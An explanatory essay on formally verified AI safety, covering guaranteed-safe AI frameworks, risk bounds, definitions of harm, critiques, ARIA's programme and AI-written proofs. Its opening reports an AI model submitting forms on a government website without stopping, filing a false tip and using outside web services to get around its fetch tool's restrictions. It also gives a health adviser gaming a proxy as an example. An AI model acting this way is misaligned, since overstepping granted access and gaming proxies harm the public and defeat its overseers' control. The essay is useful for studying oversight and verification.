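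*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that a model also submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. More detailed instructions probably would not have prevented this, but a tool that could not submit forms would have.

In another group of cases, Claude used outside web services to get around restrictions in its page-fetching tool. This fits Spera's theorem, because the tool and a public website together gave Claude access that the tool alone did not. A company that calculated the closure of its own tools would have missed this, because the outside service would not have been on its list.

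Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, and it intends to keep access off until it has confirmed that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The Philadelphia police called the delay of about two months in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". In Spera's model, removing a capability, such as internet access, can never make a safe system unsafe. That is reasonable for a test, but not for an agent whose actions keep people safe, such as one that controls a reactor's cooling water.

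## Guaranteed safe AI, built from a world model, a specification and a proof

An agent that runs a reactor's cooling needs access to the pumps, so someone has to work out the effects of its actions beforehand. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes doing this mathematically. It calls an AI system "guaranteed safe" if the system comes with a proof that the risk of a specified harm is limited, or at least a reliable numerical bound on that risk.

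### Three components

Suppose that an AI system balances a town's electricity grid. Its policy π is the rule by which it chooses actions, such as starting a generator or changing the price of power. The guarantee needs three more things:

- A world model m gives the probabilities of what happens next for each state of the grid and each action. If nobody knows a probability, the model can give a range.
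- A safety specification ψ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each policy and world model. Here ψ(π, m) might be the probability, according to m, that the town gets through a year without a blackout.
- A verifier calculates ψ(π, m) or proves that it lies within certain limits.

The system qualifies if the result falls in a permitted range, for example 0.998 or above.

Some specifications, such as "never change the price by more than 10% in an hour", concern only the AI's own outputs and don't need a world model. A specification that forbids blackouts needs a world model that includes residents, because whether a price change causes a blackout depends on how they respond. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of caution.

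"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with ad hoc tests near the bottom and a proof short enough for people to read at the top. Strong guarantees need one of the top three levels, where we at least know how much the verifier has left unchecked. A proof that is too long for anyone to follow is still acceptable, because a few hundred lines of code can check it.

The scale for specifications runs from 0 to 7. The grid examples are illustrations:

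| Level | Specification | Example for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | The company switches the system on |
| 1 | The intuitions of human judges | Engineers watch it and say whether it seems safe |
| 2 | Ordinary language, interpreted by an AI model | "Do not endanger residents" |
| 3 | Limited properties, written by hand in a formal language | No line carries more than 100 megawatts |
| 4 | Logic that uses neural networks to recognise some concepts | No line is live while a camera system detects a person touching it |
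| 5 | Many formal parts, written by AI and checked by people | Engineers check 500 rules that an AI model drafted |
| 6 | Comprehensive properties, written by hand | A formal definition of harm to a resident |
| 7 | Everything that people might want, in all contexts | The same |

The levels are ordered by how much safety each kind of specification would provide if it worked, and the most valuable specifications are among the hardest to write. The distance rules for self-driving cars are at Level 3. Level 7 may be impossible even in principle, because people want incompatible things.

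Dalrymple and colleagues also insist that an AI system be able to satisfy its specification completely. A specification such as "as few blackouts as possible" always leaves room for improvement, so a capable system might take extreme measures to prevent the last blackout. If the specification instead limits the risk of a blackout to 0.2%, the system has no reason to reduce the risk further once it is below that limit.

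### Several world models at once

Engineers may have more than one plausible world model. Suppose they give one model a weight of 0.9 and another 0.1. The yearly risk of a blackout is one in a million under the first model and one in a hundred under the second, and the limit is one in 500.

| Reading | Risk | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001 | Yes |
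| Worst case | 0.01 | No |

The framework allows either the average or the worst case across models. The average makes sense if the weights have a good basis, for instance if one in ten similar grids turned out to have a hidden fault. If the weights are guesses, the worst case is safer, but it depends heavily on which models are on the list. Adding a model in which a blackout is certain, even with a weight of one in a billion, would make every policy fail the worst-case test but hardly change the average.

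Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a compromise in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). A Bayesian method gives each model a starting weight, then shifts weight towards the models that predict the data best. To estimate risk cautiously, they multiply each model's weight by the risk of harm under that model, then use the risk from the model with the largest product.

To see why this is cautious, let w* and q* be the true model's weight and risk, and let w and q be the chosen model's. The method chooses the model with the largest product of weight and risk, so wq ≥ w*q*. With enough independent observations of the same process, the true model has the largest weight, so w* ≥ w. Therefore q ≥ q*, and the reported risk is at least as high as the true risk.

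In the example, the products are 0.0000009 and 0.001, so the method reports the second model's risk of 0.01 and the grid does not pass. It would pass once the second model's weight fell to about 1 in 10,000. Each year that a similar grid runs without a blackout multiplies the odds on that model by about 0.99, so reaching that weight would take about 700 years with one grid, or seven years with a hundred. But if the second model is right, those grids would almost certainly have a blackout in that time. Running grids is therefore a bad way to collect the evidence, and the engineers would need to get it from simulations or component tests.

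Engineers cannot use this result to tell when they have enough data. It also assumes independent observations, but observations of a grid are not independent when customers remember last week's prices. A second result by Bengio and colleagues covers dependent observations. In a simplified version, if a model is true, the expected value of 1 divided by its weight never rises as data come in. The probability that the true model's weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is therefore at most δ. If the true model started with a weight of at least 0.1, then with at least 99% probability its weight never falls below 0.001. The engineers can take the worst case among all models with at least that weight and ignore the rest, but they still have to decide how much weight the true model had at the start.

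### Residents who respond to the price

Both results assume the true model is on the list. Suppose the AI cuts the price at midnight because there is spare wind power, and car owners respond by setting their chargers to start when the price falls. If 10,000 chargers of 7 kilowatts each start together, demand jumps by 70 megawatts. Models fitted to last year's demand might all fail to predict this jump, and then even the most pessimistic of them would underestimate the risk.

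Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing people by a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and requiring the proof to hold for every behaviour in the set. For example, the model could allow any number of chargers up to 10,000 to start at once. The AI might then have to cut the price street by street. The proof would still hold whatever the residents learned, as long as they didn't buy more chargers. But most proofs become impossible if the model lets people do anything at all, as with the drivers at the junction.

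Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend checking the world model while the system runs. If demand leaves the expected range, a simpler backup controller takes over, with its own proof based on weaker assumptions. Another precaution is to give the guarantee an expiry date. If the world model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing each day, a proof about the model gives 99.9% assurance for one day but only about 69% for a year. Renewing the guarantee every morning helps only if someone notices when the model has failed.

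### What counts as harm

A blackout is easy to define, but a general-purpose assistant would need a specification that covers every kind of harm. Developers could use a measurable proxy instead, but an AI system may find ways to satisfy the proxy without avoiding the harm. An AI health adviser required to keep its users' hospital admissions low, for example, could persuade sick people to stay at home. This is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. A more capable system needs a more accurate proxy.

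Dalrymple and colleagues offer a causal definition of harm as a starting point. The world model gives each outcome a utility between 0 and 1 and includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome worse than the default and some alternative event would have caused a better one.

Suppose the AI cuts off Elm Street's power for an hour to prevent a blackout across the town. For a resident of Elm Street, normal supply has a utility of 1, the hour without power 0.6, and the blackout 0.2.

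- If the only alternative was to do nothing, the AI did no harm, because the resident would have been worse off.
- If the AI could have cut off Oak Street instead, it harmed the resident of Elm Street. Cutting off Oak Street would have harmed someone there.
- If the resident had agreed to occasional cuts in return for cheaper power, the default might be 0.6, and there would be no harm in either case.

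The definition therefore gives exact answers, but they depend on the default and the alternatives the modeller includes. A rule against all harm would forbid the AI from choosing either street, so the specification has to weigh harms to different people as well as detect them.

Harm is also harder to attribute when many systems act at once. Suppose that two companies' AI systems each add enough demand to overload the same line on its own. The line would still have failed if either system had held back, so if a cause is something without which the harm would not have happened, neither caused the blackout. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this. Under definitions by the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, one of their co-authors, both systems can count as causes because the line would not have failed if both had held back. This is sensible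 for two systems, but with a thousand small contributors, a specification based on such a definition may restrict all of them, including those whose demand would have been harmless in an ordinary week.

Learning the specification from people's choices is also difficult because different goals can explain the same choices. A customer who always picks the cheapest tariff may care only about money, or may read only the first line of a list sorted by price. More observations of the same kind will not show which explanation is correct.

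### Boundaries of persons and other living systems

In 2022, the researcher Andrew Critch proposed a way to describe some harms without listing everything that people value. Living things maintain boundaries, such as a cell's membrane or a person's skin, and countries maintain borders. Critch suggested describing violations of such boundaries mathematically. Dalrymple hoped that a specification against these violations might be enough to protect people from advanced AI. Such a specification would be at about Level 6 on the scale.

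The formal tool is a Markov blanket, a set of variables through which everything passing between two other sets must go. Critch divides the world into four parts: the inside of the person (V), the environment (E), the passive part of the boundary, such as eyes and ears (P), and the active part, such as hands and voice (A). The environment should affect V and A only through P. The amount that gets in by another route during one step is

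I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

where V′ and A′ are the next states. This is the conditional mutual information. It measures how many bits E would add to a prediction of V′ and A′ by someone who already knew V, A and P.

Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin to pick one of two candidates, then stimulates a voter's brain to choose that candidate. Nothing in V, A or P could predict the choice, which the coin determines, so the measure is 1 bit. If the machine instead speaks the candidate's name and the voter obeys, the name reaches the voter's ears first. The coin then adds no information about the choice beyond what the ears received, so the measure is 0.

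The measure can also miss a clear violation. If the machine always stimulates the brain in favour of the same candidate, the measure is again 0, because nobody is uncertain about E. A better definition would compare what the machine did with what would have happened otherwise, but nobody can observe that comparison directly.

A deeper problem is that teaching, good advice and fraud all change minds through the senses. The specification forbids teaching if it counts every change of mind as a boundary crossing, and allows fraud if it permits everything that arrives through the senses. Separating the two requires a definition of manipulation, which the work on shutdown also lacks.

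Bodies raise similar questions. People constantly breathe in molecules and microbes, so the specification has to allow some things to cross the body's boundary. A surgeon cuts through skin with the patient's consent, so the specification also needs an account of consent. An antibiotic destroys the boundaries of millions of bacteria, which are also living systems, so someone has to decide whose boundaries the specification protects.

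A system can also do great harm without crossing any boundary. If AI companies bought up most of the farmland in a region and grew fuel crops on it, people there could go hungry even though nobody had touched them. Supporters could reply that property and access to food are boundaries too, but then the specification would have to include a theory of who is entitled to what. The proposal is most promising for physical intrusions, such as a robot arm entering the space around a person, where engineers can already write the rule at Level 3.

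### Dickson's objections and the replies

Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the framework will not produce strong guarantees against the most serious threats from AI in the near term. Nora Ammann and Steve Omohundro, two of Dalrymple's co-authors, have defended the approach, and their joint paper anticipates several of the objections.

**Proofs apply only to symbols, so a verified system can still fail in the world.** Engineers verified software for the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, but the proof covered only errors in the program, not a short circuit or the landing itself. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. On those figures, about 40% of missions would still fail with perfect software.

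The paper proposing the framework accepts that a guarantee is relative to a world model, but replies that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world and that a world model at least states them openly. This is a good reply to the charge that the method is pointless, but it also means that "guaranteed" promises less than it appears to. The paper gives the example of bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, while fewer than 0.4% now fail per decade. That improvement came largely from better theory and better estimates, the kind of progress Dickson expects.

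**The most serious threats are too complex to model.** Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require predicting its effects on a human body. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A reader commented on the essay that the framework also proposes much narrower guarantees, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain listed pathogens.

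Both points are fair. The paper mentions the narrow version, but it also describes an AI system that would bound the risk of harmful uses for any given sequence. A list needs no model of the body, but it doesn't cover a new pathogen or harmless-looking fragments that a customer orders separately and joins later.

**Nobody can measure the starting conditions.** Even a perfect model needs data about the present state of the world. Researchers at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that physics alone is not enough to determine whether a molecule is toxic, and they suggest cautious inference from observations. Caution sometimes reduces the data needed, as with the drones that braked when their boxes overlapped, which did not need data about one another's intentions. But a bound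 loose enough to cover every possible reaction of a human brain would rule out almost any conversation.

Dickson expects AI to be useful for proving theorems, but to help too late with modelling and specification, which Dickson thinks are the main difficulties. On this view, major help with those would come only from superintelligence, if at all, and by then the dangers would already have arrived. Omohundro accepted that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of serious obstacles, but expected that over the next decade much more powerful adversaries would make these methods more necessary, and that AI systems would become much better at mathematics and make proofs easier to produce. Omohundro was right about mathematics, but this does not refute Dickson, who had already accepted that AI would help with proofs.

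**Nobody can tell whether a proof describes the machine they are using.** A buyer can check the proof that comes with a DNA synthesiser, but not that every transistor inside matches the design. The user of an online chatbot cannot even see the machine. Dickson concludes that guarantees about such machines would require continual physical inspection. Dalrymple and colleagues had proposed hardware that erases its secret keys if anyone tampers with it, so that it could no longer be authenticated as the verified machine. This might work for a chip, but the buyer must still trust the factory. Ammann's May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, lists the problem among those that need further research, so the two sides largely agree on this point.

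Dickson's argument is strongest against guarantees about diseases, public opinion and other processes that occur in human bodies and minds, and much weaker against guarantees about machines that people can design to be simple. The dispute is therefore mostly about how many serious threats involve such a machine at some point.

### ARIA changes course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has put £59 million into Safeguarded AI, a programme to develop the approach. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple and will run until the end of 2027. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade others that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies each action before approving it.

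In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have paid a team to build specialised AI for these tasks. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple had found each leading AI model over the previous year more capable than expected, and concluded that general-purpose models would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would select no team. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work to tools that any AI model could use.

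Ammann, who now directs the programme, gives a second reason in the May 2026 thesis: international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. One of Dalrymple's ideas was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now send data over the internet instead of dedicated wires.

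The new starting point avoids much of the difficulty of writing specifications, although neither reason for the change is that they proved too hard to write. "No attacker can read this memory" is far easier to state formally than "no resident comes to harm". The thesis still lists energy, medicine and climate modelling among later applications. For scientific models, Ammann suggests the aim may have to shift from proving them correct to proving them consistent.

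Much of the remaining work concerns the role of people. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, so the programme is also funding ways for people to write and check them. It also aims to have affected groups deliberate about acceptable risks.

The thesis gives one general form for a specification, an upper limit on the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. A system can meet such a limit without a guarantee that nothing bad will ever happen. Suppose that engineers balance the grid by hand with a 2% yearly risk of a blackout, and the specification lets an AI system raise that risk by at most 0.1 percentage points. An AI system with a yearly risk of 1.5% would meet the specification.

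But the comparison changes as people come to rely on the system. Ten years later, the engineers have retired and nobody can balance the grid by hand. By then, doing nothing carries a 60% risk of a blackout, so an AI system with a 30% risk also passes. Regulators could keep 2% as the baseline, just as a reviewer can compare each change with the original plant, but they would then have to judge how the old arrangements would have coped with a grid that has since changed.

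*Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, supports using AI to build verified software but argues that this cannot replace work on the safety of AI itself. That limit applies to ARIA's new plan. A verified firewall makes it harder for an AI system to break into a power station, but it does not prevent bad decisions by an AI system that the station's owners have installed.

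### Cheaper proofs

In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof that seL4, the small central part of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The program had 8,700 lines of code, and the proof had about 200,000. The project took around 20 person-years, or about half a working day per line of code.

The American defence research agency DARPA then tested such methods on vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. The verified components, including seL4, withstood long attacks by professional hackers on real systems, including a helicopter. In one test, the hackers began with control of the computer partition that ran the camera and still could not interfere with the flight. These methods remained rare, however, because the proofs were expensive.

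Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that AI would change this. A language model may produce many invalid proofs, but a small, trusted checker rejects every one and the model tries again, so the reliability of the result depends on the checker rather than the model.

In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 widely used software libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, puts the result at 180 million lines, which would have taken people about 18,000 years of work at the pace of the seL4 project. The comparison is rough because AI models can write very long proofs of simple facts, but the human work required has clearly fallen enormously.

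The properties are modest. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they require a program to exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. They cover 239 entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. They do not require correct output, so a library that turned every photograph into a black square could satisfy them.

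This helps explain how so many proofs were possible at once. "Does not crash" means the same for every library, and the libraries already had tests that marked where to start. Nobody had to write down what each library was meant to do. The seL4 researchers had to do this for their program, so their proof establishes much more about it.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured what can happen when an AI model writes both a program and its specification. They reproduced an existing method in which Claude Opus 4.7, now an older model, solves short programming problems in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs on one benchmark, but 94.7% of the accepted programs contained no formal guarantee about their results, and only 1.9% contained one that referred to the separate specification. Dafny had checked other things,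 such as that the programs would finish.

The 1.9% figure is low partly because of style, since a program can contain a meaningful promise without referring to another file. The 94.7% figure is more informative. The original method did not require such promises, so the programs had not failed at their task, but anyone who read only the acceptance rate would have greatly overestimated what the proofs covered.

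A specification can also be too weak. Suppose a program should return the largest number in a list, but its specification requires only that the result is not negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it, even for the list 5, 3, 7. Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own method, which requires every proof to refer to the specification. On two sets of problems, 11% and 15% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests. Weak specifications probably explain many of these failures, although errors in translating the programs into another language could also cause them.

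Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, draw the same conclusion from practice. They describe an engineer at Anthropic who gave a newer Claude model a couple of short prompts to formalise some software and got 16 sets of bug fixes. They consider this an excellent way to find bugs, but not evidence that the software is correct, because the model also chose the assumptions. Their company sells verification services and benefits if specifications still need experts, but the results of Vempaty and colleagues support their conclusion.

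AI can also help with specifications. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having it search for cases in which two drafts disagree. One draft for the largest-number program might require the result to be at least as large as every number in the list, and another might add that the result must be in the list. For the list 5, 3, 7, the first draft accepts 100 and the second rejects it. A person can see at once that the second is right. For the grid, the AI might find a case in which one draft cuts off Elm Street and the other cuts off Oak Street, and the residents would have to settle which street it should be.

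Attackers also adapt to proofs, and have broken into verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware. In the best-known technique, called Rowhammer, a program uses only permitted operations, but reads the same rows of a memory chip so often that electrical interference changes the data in neighbouring rows. A proof that no program can alter another's memory remains mathematically correct, but it applies only to chips in which reading one row never changes the next.
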